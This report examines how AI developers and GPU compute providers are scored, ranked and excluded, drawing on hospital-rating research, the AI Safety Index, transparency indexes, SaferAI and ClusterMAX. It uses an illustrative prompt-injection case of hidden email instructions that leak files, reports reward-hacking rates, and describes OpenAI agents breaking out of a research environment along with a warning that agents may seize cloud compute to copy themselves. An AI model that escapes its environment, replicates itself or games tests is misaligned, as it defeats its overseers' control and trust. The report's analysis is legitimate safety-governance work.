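# Scoring, Ranking and Excluding AI Developers and Compute Providers

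## What it means to score, rank and exclude suppliers

Supplier rating means measuring companies on something that matters to their customers or the public, turning the measurements into a number or grade, and attaching consequences to the result. The US federal government grades its contractors. England's health service gave its hospitals stars between 2001 and 2005, and a group of employers in Wisconsin once sent their staff a list of local hospitals ranked by deaths and complications. In the last few years, non-profits, start-ups and university groups have started rating the companies behind artificial intelligence (AI).

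This report is mainly about *AI developers*, which train and release AI models, and *compute providers*, which rent out the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run them. *Supplier* covers both, as well as the ordinary contractors and hospitals that most of the evidence comes from. An *indicator* is one measured item, such as the share of simulated attacks that a model resists. The rater combines indicators into a *score*, which may be a number or a grade. A *comparative table* is a published list that shows suppliers' scores side by side. *Exclusion* is any decision that stops a supplier from competing for or holding contracts.

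### Who takes part

A rated company has a good deal of influence over what goes into its own score, because it holds most of the facts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside assessments of AI developers rely on public information, and that much of what an assessor would want to see is confidential, often for good reason.

Different kinds of organisation rate AI developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gathered evidence from public documents and a company survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), and seven outside experts used it to grade nine developers from A to F. Gray Swan, a start-up, uses its own laboratory tests for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which went online in December 2026. Raters are not always independent of the companies they rate. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between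 AI Models*, Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has also developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, whose models it rates.

Buyers range from a person choosing an app to a ministry choosing a data centre. Some buyers are also raters, like the Wisconsin employers, who were paying for hospital care.

A regulator can compel developers to comply, while the others can only ask. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave developers of the most capable ("frontier") models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Three bills before Congress would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. Blocking a model keeps one product off the market, whereas exclusion bars a company from a buyer's contracts.

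That leaves the public, who bear much of the harm when a supplier fails, and whose opinion gives a bad grade its sting.

### Model, company or contract

Raters usually score a model, a company, or a company's work on one contract.

Gray Swan rates models by running new releases through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and publishes the results for each model. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The results let buyers compare two models directly, but they don't rate the developer, whose models can score very differently. On the test of reward hacking (an AI system cheating to complete an ordinary task), Gray Swan reports a rate of 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, while iAfrica gives 62.8% for the same company's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

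Testing a released model also cannot reveal every risk. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of judging the whole from a part an "abstraction error". In their clearest example, a developer guards its public product well but leaves its training machines exposed, so a thief can copy the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and run it without any of the safeguards. A model used only inside the company can also do harm. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation: its models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who decides what and how. If the developer rents its hardware, the compute provider presumably holds some of the evidence auditors need, which is one reason to rate compute providers as well.

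*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes a legal argument for focusing on the company rather than the model. Lawmakers who want to regulate dangerous models need some property to identify them, and such properties quickly become outdated. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, used the amount of training compute. OpenAI's small o1-mini model would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold, yet it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

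A company's overall rating depends heavily on what the rater chooses to count. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' written safety policies on 65 criteria and gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, another rating, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it counted different things. Neither result is necessarily wrong, but a buyer who sees only one will not know how much the scores depend on the choice of criteria.

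Contract ratings are narrower still. *Past performance* is a supplier's record on earlier contracts, which a buyer uses to judge its bids for new ones. The official who rates a contractor assesses whether the buyer got what it ordered. An AI developer could get top ratings for delivering a translation tool on time while neglecting the security of a model that the buyer never used.

### Four routes from a score to safety

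Suppose an AI developer called Brackwater sells an assistant that reads office email. An outsider can hide instructions in a message that make the assistant send out confidential files. A rater tests for this flaw and ranks Brackwater last. There are four ways this ranking might get the flaw fixed.

**Customers choose differently.** A hospital chain sees the table and buys from a competitor, so Brackwater repairs the assistant to win back business. Health researchers call this the selection pathway. It works only if customers see the score, understand it, care about what it measures and can buy elsewhere. Some customers may not care. *Effect of Publicly Reporting Performance Data of Medicine Use on Injection Use* gives the example of patients who like injections and will not hold a high injection rate against a doctor. Similarly, a customer who finds an AI model's refusals annoying may not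 mind if its developer scores low on strict safeguards.

The evidence for this route is mixed. In *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals’ performance*, Prang, Maritz and colleagues (2021) reviewed 45 studies and found moderate evidence that published data inform choice. One of those studies, by Mukamel and colleagues (2004), found that higher reported mortality cut a New York heart surgeon's odds of selection by about 7% to 8%. But a US randomised trial by Gourevitch and colleagues (2019) found no effect, with 6.8% of women in the intervention group choosing hospitals with low caesarean rates, against 7.0% in the control group. Prang and colleagues suggest that people often see no difference between providers, or do not trust or understand the data.

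**Reputation suffers.** No customer leaves Brackwater, but a newspaper prints the table, two engineers turn down job offers, and the chief executive orders a repair out of embarrassment. This route depends on publicity and on managers who care how they look.

The Wisconsin employers' list produced some of the best evidence on how public ratings affect hospitals. Researchers compared the 24 hospitals on the list with 98 others in the state, which they had randomly assigned to receive either a private report on their own results or nothing. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) found that nine months later the publicly rated hospitals were running an average of 3.4 out of seven improvement activities in maternity care, compared with 2.5 in the private-report group and 2.0 in the group that received nothing. *Hospital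 Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) followed up after two years. Of the eight publicly rated hospitals that had started with worse-than-expected maternity scores, only one still had such a score, while about two thirds of the poor scorers in the private-report group were still poor. The publicly rated hospitals' market shares did not change significantly.

The hospitals on the public list were not randomly assigned to it, and one of the team's analyses found no difference between public and private reporting, though that result depended on a single large hospital whose rating had declined. So it remains possible that some suppliers will improve simply because they are shown their own results. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, judge from the evidence as a whole that private feedback is a weak incentive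 to improve. They adopt a hypothesis from Hibbard's research group that a rating has an effect only if it ranks suppliers, is widely published, is easy for the public to understand, and is followed by later reports that show whether anyone improved.

Bevan and Hamblin studied ambulance services in the UK, whose countries shared a target of reaching 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. England was the only country to tie the target to published star ratings and the only one to meet it. Reputation was not the only thing at stake, since the chief executive of a zero-star service could lose their job. Bevan and Hamblin also found signs that some English services had gamed the figures.

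**Contract awards shift.** A ministry gives security a tenth of the marks in a tender. Brackwater loses narrowly to a more expensive rival because of a security flaw, which it fixes before the next tender. The buyer is a professional, which ought to solve the problem of customers who ignore scores. Above all, this route needs scores that differ enough to separate the bidders.

US experience shows how rating suppliers can go wrong. Until the 1990s, federal officials thought it unfair to hold a contractor's record against it. A 1995 rule told them to consider past performance in all but the smaller negotiated competitive purchases. Steven Kelman, who ran the Office of Federal Procurement Policy at the time, writes in Brookings' *Idea to retire* that the results disappointed him. Contractors could appeal a rating to a more senior official, so an official who gave an honest bad grade might spend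 tens of hours defending it, while a high grade needed no defence. Grades drifted upward until they seldom distinguished one bidder from another, and officials stopped taking them seriously. Kelman thinks the rule had at least some effect on contractors, though this is one insider's judgement rather than a measured result.

**The buyer excludes the supplier.** The ministry sets a *cut-off*, the score below which a consequence follows. Brackwater falls below it and cannot sell to the ministry until outside testers confirm the repair. Exclusion takes several legal forms. A *suspension* excludes a supplier while an investigation or legal proceeding runs. *Debarment* formally excludes it for a fixed period, after notice and a chance to reply. *Self-cleaning* means the steps a supplier takes to show that it has removed the cause of its exclusion.

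Excluding suppliers requires a buyer with the authority to do so and other suppliers who can do the job. The second condition can be harder to meet. When British ministers tried to make hospitals compete in the 1990s, they could not let a failing hospital go out of business because they were responsible for people's access to local care, as Bevan and Hamblin explain. Frontier AI may be in a similar position. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten US firms at the frontier, so a US government buyer that barred two of them would lose between a fifth and two fifths of its domestic suppliers.

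Reputation differs from the other routes because it can work where there is no alternative supplier. England's star ratings put pressure on the people running a hospital while the hospital stayed open. That may be the most useful fact in the hospital literature for a buyer who depends on one or two AI developers. All four routes, however, require a score that tracks safety.

### The rival claim

The opposing argument is that suppliers will improve their scores instead of the safety of their products. Brackwater's engineers, for example, might notice that the rater's test messages all share a certain layout, and train the assistant to ignore instructions in any message with that layout. Brackwater would climb from last place to second. The hospital chain would then buy the assistant with some confidence, and an attacker who used a different layout would steal the patient files.

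*Gaming* is raising a score without making the improvement that the score is meant to show. It is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people are rewarded for it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version, in which chasing the measure eventually does nothing for the real goal, from a strong version, in which it harms the goal. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) retells a case of the strong version from colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, and catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

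A company can raise its score without becoming safer, even if it doesn't cheat. The Future of Life Institute publishes advice on how each company can raise its future grade "with relatively modest effort", and for several companies this includes publishing a full safety framework. A company might change how it works in order to write one, or it might just write the document. The institute itself found that the frameworks already published have "weak teeth". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that better frameworks could improve safety substantially, but acknowledges that this assumes higher-quality frameworks go along with lower risk.

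The more government business a supplier stands to lose, the more reason it has both to fix a flaw and to hide it. Its choice will depend largely on which costs less, and the designer of the scheme has some control over those costs.

### The designer's decisions, in order

1. Whose behaviour the score should change, and by which of the four routes. This mostly settles whether to rate models, companies or contracts.
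2. Which indicators to use. AI developers and compute providers need different ones.
3. How to combine the indicators into a grade or a rank, and where to put any cut-off.
4. What evidence to accept from suppliers, and who checks it.
5. Where a supplier could game the score most cheaply, and what would give it away.
6. Whether to publish a comparative table, in what form, and how often to update it.
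7. How much the score should count when a buyer awards a contract.
8. What leads to exclusion, who decides, and how an excluded supplier gets back in.
9. What evidence from outside the score would show that suppliers had become safer. The test itself comes last, but the designer has to collect the "before" figures ahead of the first published score.

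## Choosing what to measure in AI developers

A rater can score Brackwater's leaky email assistant in several ways. It can send the assistant a thousand messages with hidden instructions and count how often files get out, or count the leaks customers have reported. It can look at what Brackwater does to prevent leaks, such as whether its engineers attack the assistant themselves before each release and whether a person has to approve any file that leaves the company. Or it can look at what Brackwater publishes, such as test results or a promise to tell customers about leaks.

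Leaks and test results are *outcome* indicators. Approval steps and test attacks by the company's own engineers are *practice* indicators. Published results and promises are *disclosure* indicators. Ratings of AI developers mix all three, often in a single grade, and much of the disagreement between ratings comes from this mixing.

### What each kind can show

Outcomes are the most direct measure of safety. If 80 of the thousand messages work this year and only 8 work next year, the assistant has very probably improved, unless Brackwater trained it on the test.

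Counts of real incidents are harder to interpret. A company with ten times as many users will have about ten times as many incidents, other things being equal, and a company that looks for incidents will find more of them. For disasters that have never happened, every developer has a count of zero, careful or not. A developer that ran a 14% risk of catastrophe with every release would still have a one-in-twenty chance of releasing 20 models without one, so a clean record of that length can't rule out a level of risk that no buyer would knowingly accept.

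Tests can be run before a model causes harm, but they cover only what the tester thought to test, and the results mean little if the model was trained on the answers. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers and found that none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute regard passing the standard safety benchmarks as little more than "basic functionality". They also noted good benchmark results alongside lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's products had contributed to self-harm and deaths.

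Practices matter most where outcomes are too rare to count. The trouble is that a company can have a practice that doesn't work, or that comes too late. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. A rater with a box marked "external testing" would tick it, although the model had by then been running for some time among OpenAI's own staff and systems. (OpenAI was also the only company to say anything about the timing, so its candour is what exposed it.)

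Disclosure is easy to check because anyone can see whether a document exists. Outsiders also learn about most practices through disclosure, so the two are easy to confuse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company may be more or less careful than its documents suggest. xAI, for example, promised in its safety framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them.

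Raters tend to rely on published material because it is what they can get. The institute says it chose indicators where it could find meaningful differences between companies, and left out spending on security for model weights because companies rarely disclose it. Its reviewers look instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. Those assessments cover whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but they don't show how well the company protects its own weights, which is what matters in the stolen-weights case that Brundage and colleagues worry about.

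### The AI Safety Index

For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute picked companies mainly by capability. It started from the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models, as of April 11, 2026. It then considered which companies were still investing in frontier systems, and wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten but kept its place for one more edition because of its sustained investment. The nine companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China, and Mistral from France.

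Choosing companies this way makes sense if the worry is what the most powerful models might do. It is less useful to a hospital buying from a small developer like Brackwater, which would never be included.

The institute gathered public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and emailed each company 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. It did not independently verify the companies' claims. Seven unpaid reviewers, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Oxford governance researcher Robert Trager, used the evidence to give each company a letter grade in each domain, and the institute averaged the results. The 37 indicators had no fixed weights within the domains, so they informed the reviewers' judgment rather than being scored individually. The grades ran from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

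The six domains are risk assessment (six indicators), current harms (nine), safety frameworks (four), existential safety (four), governance and accountability (four), and information sharing (ten). "Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from systems that match or exceed human abilities. The institute gave it its own domain because the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover it.

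The domains cut across the kinds of indicator. Sorted by what a reviewer actually has to look at, the 37 come out roughly like this:

| Kind | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Outcomes (5) | Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark; Stanford's HELM AIR benchmark; TrustLLM benchmark; Center for AI Safety benchmarks; major safety incidents and the company's response |
| Practices (15) | Dangerous capability evaluations; human uplift trials; independent review of safety evaluations; external testing before release; bug bounties; protecting safeguards from fine-tuning; watermarking; user privacy; military use; monitoring and control of models used internally; technical safety research; support for outside safety research; company structure and mandate; quality of the whistleblowing policy; reporting culture and whistleblowing record |
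| Disclosure (12) | Openness about elicitation methods; the published safety framework's treatment of risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and risk governance (four indicators); existential safety strategy; openness of the whistleblowing policy; system prompts; behaviour specification; reporting to the G7's Hiroshima process; answering the institute's survey; reporting serious incidents |
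| Positions (5) | Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI; the safety commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit; endorsing the October 2025 superintelligence statement; leaders' public engagement with extreme risks; policy on AI safety laws |

A human uplift trial is a controlled experiment that measures how much an AI system increases people's ability to cause harm. Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out everything a model can do. Fine-tuning is further training, which can remove a model's safeguards. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a developer gives its model.

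Sorting the indicators involves judgement. The four framework indicators describe practices, but they appear under disclosure because the reviewers grade a published document. Incident reporting could go in either row. The last row holds five indicators that don't fit any of the three kinds and record what a company has signed, endorsed or argued for.

If reviewers weighed every indicator within a domain equally, the five outcomes would make up about 9% of the overall grade and the five positions about 8%. Reviewers could choose other weights, and their comments suggest that they gave serious incidents a lot of weight. xAI got an F for current harms, and reviewers criticized it over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors. Still, it is odd for a safety index to offer about as many points for positions as for measured results.

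None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute was assessing, so this practice indicator did not distinguish between them. That finding is useful and may be a reason to keep the indicator, but the indicator can't help rank the companies until at least one of them runs such a trial.

### Points for answering, signing and agreeing

Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. This has some justification, because a company that doesn't reply is withholding information that reviewers could use. Meta and Google DeepMind, for example, gave details of their whistleblowing arrangements in the survey rather than publishing a policy. But a reply already helps the company by supplying evidence for other indicators, so giving credit for replying counts it twice. The indicator also measures how well a company gets on with its rater, which seems out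 of place in a safety grade.

The five companies that answered took the top five places. Conscientious companies may be more likely to answer surveys, or answering may raise grades, and we can't tell which from the table. The indicator's direct effect is probably small. With equal weights, moving from F to A on it would add about 0.07 to an overall score on the institute's scale, where an A is worth 4. That is enough to reverse the order of Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87), but not of any other adjacent pair in the table.

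The superintelligence statement is harder to defend as an indicator. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. The indicator records whether a company agrees with that policy, which may reveal something about its leaders. But a careful company could decline to sign because it thinks a ban is unworkable, and a reckless one could sign and carry on as before.

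Signatures on official commitments have a similar weakness. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues list both among six companies that had not done so. The institute's reviewers still gave the companies without frameworks a little credit for signing, though one reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic".

The institute's own findings count against scoring what leaders say in public. It found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation, and it concluded that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". If that is right, an index should probably give speeches and pledges no points, or count them only when later evidence shows that the company kept its word.

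Military use is one of two indicators added in this edition. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) is right that military use alone doesn't show that a model is unsafe, though selling to an army may be wrong and an AI system that helps choose targets can kill people. The reviewers also applied the indicator unevenly. The institute reports that they explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped earlier bans and xAI and Mistral were pursuing defence work.

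### Why a transparency score is not a safety score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies only on what they disclose about their foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can adapt to many uses. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the third edition in December 2025. It has 100 indicators: 34 on the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use it and what the company does after release.

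Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven wrote their own transparency reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers gathered the information themselves. They used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed and checked its findings by hand. Companies could then clarify their practices and improve their disclosures. IBM came first with 95 out of 100, and xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, tied for last with 14. The average was about 41.

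They do this because most measurement in AI focuses on the technology, while companies make the decisions that shape it. They argue that outsiders need information about those decisions to hold companies to account and to reduce harm. They don't claim that a company with a high score is safe, and the indicators show why that would be a mistaken reading.

The index credits a company for publishing what it does, even though what it does may be bad. Brackwater could earn a point for disclosing its major security incidents even if it had one every week. It could earn more for reporting the energy use, carbon emissions and water use from training its model, which have no bearing on whether the assistant leaks files.

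The two indexes conflict over open weights. Wan and colleagues give a point for releasing a model's weights openly. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers look at whether a company stops fine-tuning from disabling its safeguards, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the weights and retrain them. A developer that releases its weights would therefore probably score higher on the first index and lower on the second. Both indicators are reasonable, because open weights help outside researchers find faults but also help anyone who wants to remove the safeguards.

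A transparency score also reflects how much effort a company puts into the assessment. Wan and colleagues found that companies which prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher. Developers that sell mainly to businesses also scored higher, perhaps because corporate customers demand paperwork. Five of the biggest companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little to gain from a high one. If they are right, publishing a transparency ranking will end some of the worst secrecy among large developers but have little effect after that.

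The transparency scores in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) match the institute's safety grades only loosely. DeepSeek scored 32 for transparency, in the same middle group as Anthropic and OpenAI, yet the institute gave it an F for safety. The institute did not grade IBM, the most transparent developer, so its index can't be used to check whether IBM is also safe.

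### Grading the promises

SaferAI, a non-profit research group, rates what companies promise to do. On its behalf, Stelling and colleagues read the safety frameworks of 12 developers, which explain how each company will identify and limit catastrophic risks. They scored each framework against 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. They could give 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, with smaller steps near the bottom because they thought it important to distinguish a bare mention from no mention.

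One criterion is whether a company says how much risk it will accept. Meta got 75% because it describes the catastrophes it wants to prevent in each area. xAI got 50% because it gives a figure for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage) but nothing equivalent for loss of control over its systems. Google DeepMind got 10% because it refers to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the words.

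Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the business-focused developer Cohere had the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because SaferAI deliberately took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed dangerous technology for decades. AI companies have had only a few years, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. But they argue that a company that copied the best existing provision on each criterion would score 51%, so companies could close most of the gap to that level if they chose to.

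SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered everything a company had published. It later narrowed them to frameworks because a framework is a standing commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. The broader scope also favored large companies, which publish more, and model cards vary so much, even within one company, that they were hard to mark consistently. Firm wording also scores higher than vague wording, because a phrase like "we may consider" contains nothing an outsider can check.

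GovAI's earlier *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposed seven broad criteria, each graded from A to F. Stelling and colleagues object that it is unclear what a company would have to do to show qualities such as robustness. Their own narrow criteria solve that problem, but a company can satisfy the wording and miss the purpose. They say they assess whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good. Brackwater could promise to withdraw its assistant whenever more than 60% of test attacks succeed. That promise would protect hardly anyone, but it would be a measurable standard for a safeguard, a criterion on which none of the 12 companies scored above 10%.

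Marks that depend on a document can also change when somebody edits it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which reproduces SaferAI's marks from July 2025, gives xAI 57% for setting a risk tolerance, with Meta second at 24%. In the later ratings, xAI has 13%. It had replaced a draft framework in August 2025 with a final version that dropped some specific thresholds, and SaferAI seems to have changed its criteria as well. Readers can't tell from these numbers whether anything changed in xAI's laboratories.

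A developer may also name a person responsible for each main risk without giving that person the power to stop a release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) reports that SaferAI gave xAI 75% for naming such people and Anthropic 25%. A year later, the institute's reviewers complained that xAI had no defined decision-making authority.

SaferAI also has a possible conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. SaferAI discloses this, and the result needn't be due to favouritism, since a company that drafts its framework with the rater's help will tend to include what the rater looks for. But that gives other companies good reason to question how much G42's rank means.

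### The same company under different schemes

Meta came fourth of 12 in the ratings by Stelling and colleagues, one point ahead of Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute also ranked Meta fourth, but gave it a D+, well below Google DeepMind's C. Meta finished in the bottom half of the transparency index, although it had released its model's weights.

SaferAI explains its result by saying that Meta's framework has clearer commitments on risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a danger could turn into harm. Meta scored 41% for this, the highest of the 12 companies. Its framework also goes into more detail about monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion. These differences matter, but the lead is small. If the 65 criteria had equal weight, marking about three of them one step differently in the middle of the scale would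 erase it.

Besides the framework, the institute's reviewers considered a lot of evidence that SaferAI's method deliberately excludes, and much of it was bad for Meta. They cited incidents involving sexual companion chatbots and a $375 million jury finding over children's safety, and gave the company a D- for current harms. They thought its whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and trying to suppress dissent in other ways.

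The comparison is more telling in the institute's safety frameworks domain, because SaferAI supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for it. The institute's reviewers still reversed SaferAI's order for the two companies, giving Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Timing may explain some of the difference, as both companies had updated their frameworks by then. But the reviewers also saw Meta's threat modelling as a strength, as SaferAI had. They marked the company down for its weak treatment of chemical and biological risks, its undisclosed thresholds and its board's lack of power over releases. The two sets of raters agree fairly well on what Meta has written but disagree about which parts matter most.

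Which result to use depends on the decision. A school choosing a chatbot should care a lot about the jury finding and not much about risk modelling. A regulator who wants to know what a company has committed to do before its next model arrives would learn more from SaferAI.

### Objections from companies and buyers

Mistral, which the institute ranked last, told the AFP news agency that the index did not suit its way of developing AI. Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, answered that his team had contacted Mistral many times and that the company had not responded to the survey.

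The objection has some merit, and Tegmark's reply doesn't really answer it. Protecting safeguards from fine-tuning and monitoring how people use a model are both much easier for a company that keeps the model on its own computers. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework, and Mistral hasn't. Its models also did badly on the safety benchmarks. In the transparency index, open developers on average outscored closed ones, but Mistral, which was not among the five developers counted as open, was in the bottom group with xAI and Midjourney. A fairer set of indicators might have moved Mistral up a place or two, but a good grade would still have been very unlikely.

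Chinese companies could make a related complaint, because the disclosure indicators give much of their credit for voluntarily publishing policies, which is common among American developers. Chinese developers answer to binding national rules on matters such as security assessments and content labelling, and may see less reason to publish policies voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute tried to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain and letting them decide how much it should count. The reviewers concluded that the framework grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud mostly reflected their legal environment rather than the companies' own leadership. That is a defensible way to grade a company's own efforts, but a buyer who only wants to know how risky the product is may not care whether the company took a precaution voluntarily or because the law required it.

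Some of the sharpest criticism came from the panel itself. One reviewer thought that companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly and never explained how they chose which risks to test. The reviewer warned that this encourages companies to advertise themselves as safer than their rivals when, for the largest risks, the differences are marginal. Another doubted that interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, should be treated as a main safety strategy, because "detection is not prevention". Technical safety research is one of the 37 indicators and earned the leading companies much of their credit under existential safety, so this reviewer was questioning what the index should reward.

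Other organisations rated companies in 2026. According to eWeek, a UC Berkeley assessment in April compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against a list of high-priority practices for general-purpose AI. It found that they followed the practices to varying degrees and recommended better documentation and controls. SaferAI updated its ratings in July. In early December, the Future of Life Institute's home page still featured the Summer 2026 edition. Gray Swan's tracker, which is newer, rates models.

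eWeek's own objection, that the institute's grades don't certify how any model behaves in use, may be the most practical one for a buyer. A company with good governance can still sell a product that fails under attack. If Brackwater were large enough to be rated, it could publish a detailed framework, answer every survey and hire outside testers to check whether its model helps with bioweapons, and its assistant would still send out the hospital's files. eWeek advises purchasing and security teams to ask suppliers for current evaluation results, independent tests where they exist, and plans for monitoring and incidents. The hospital should also run its own test by hiding instructions in the kind of email its staff receive.

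## Choosing what to measure in compute providers

Brackwater rents the computers that run its email assistant from a company with several hundred other customers, so the hospital's messages cross that company's network and are stored on its disks. Even if Brackwater fixed the assistant completely, another customer might break into Brackwater's machines from its own and copy the files, and a rating of Brackwater would probably not reflect this risk.

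Most of the chips AI companies rent are graphics processors (GPUs). Large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent them out, and so do specialists such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which the industry calls neoclouds.

### What a provider controls

Cloud companies make money by letting customers share equipment, so they have to keep those customers separate. The cheapest method is to put each customer's software in a container, which separates programs that run on one shared operating system. A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, is harder for software to escape from than a container. Providers also have to separate customers on the network, in storage and in the tools that monitor the machines.

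Some compute providers do a poor job of keeping customers separate from one another. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports on tests of providers that the research firm SemiAnalysis ran between April and July 2026. On one network, the testers could list 532 machine names and connection points, some of which belonged to other customers. Another provider's dashboard was meant to display only the customer's own data, but the key behind it could fetch records from every customer, including banks and a national intelligence agency. At a third provider, the testers ran their own code inside a second account that the provider had opened for them. One of the real customers on that system sold access to AI models, so an attacker could have read what its users typed and perhaps altered the answers they got. The testers used flaws that were already public, some for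 more than three years, so a competent attacker could presumably have done the same.

The provider also holds the developer's models. Its staff control the buildings, the disks and often the master keys. On one cluster (a group of connected machines), a single one of the provider's keys gave full control of every machine. According to Nanos and colleagues, the leading AI developers protect themselves by renting whole machines and generally letting the provider look at their systems but not change them. Lambda, a neocloud, sells a private service on hardware reserved for one customer. A developer as small as Brackwater may not be able to afford reserved hardware. It then also depends on the provider to clean machines properly between customers. Wiping the disks is not enough, because some network cards contain small computers that can stay infected.

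Providers know who pays them, and they can refuse a customer or cut off one they already have. This matters if someone rents thousands of GPUs to train a dangerous model, and it may matter if an AI system tries to obtain computing power for itself. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of the company's research environment and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later warned that the next agents like these would try to take over a neocloud, a cloud company that specializes in renting out GPUs, and run more copies of themselves.

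When something goes wrong, the provider may be the only one who knows, and it has a reason to keep quiet. In April 2026 one provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword a published security finding because it could damage the brand. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected a date.

Reliability has a weaker connection to safety. If a training run crashes, the developer mostly loses money. But if a hospital depends on an AI system, an outage can hurt patients. And if the developer's monitoring runs on the same machines, the developer will be unable to monitor its models just when they are failing.

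### How ClusterMAX rates providers

SemiAnalysis's ClusterMAX, the best-known rating of compute providers, started in March 2025 with 26 providers. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) expanded it to 84 that November and drew on interviews with more than 140 customers. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), released on September 23, 2026, covers 77 providers and draws on well over 200 customer interviews.

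Version 2.0 had four medal tiers: Platinum, Gold, Silver and Bronze. It labelled the remaining providers "Underperforming" if they had at least one critical fault, or "Unavailable" if SemiAnalysis couldn't test them. Version 3.0 added a "Participation Ribbon" just below Bronze for 15 providers that do the bare minimum.

To rate a provider, SemiAnalysis rents or borrows its machines, reads its documents and talks to its customers. Some of the tests are very simple. In version 2.0, testers timed how long it took to install PyTorch, a standard software library for building AI models. The best providers took about 3.2 seconds, the median was 8.5 seconds, and one Bronze provider took 41.2 seconds. Nanos and colleagues treat such delays as signs of deeper faults in networks and storage. They acknowledge that a test of about five days can't measure reliability over time, which is one reason they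 interview customers.

Twenty-five providers handed over 32 clusters for extensive testing in version 3.0. The others got lighter tests or a general analysis of their business, so two medals may be based on different amounts of evidence.

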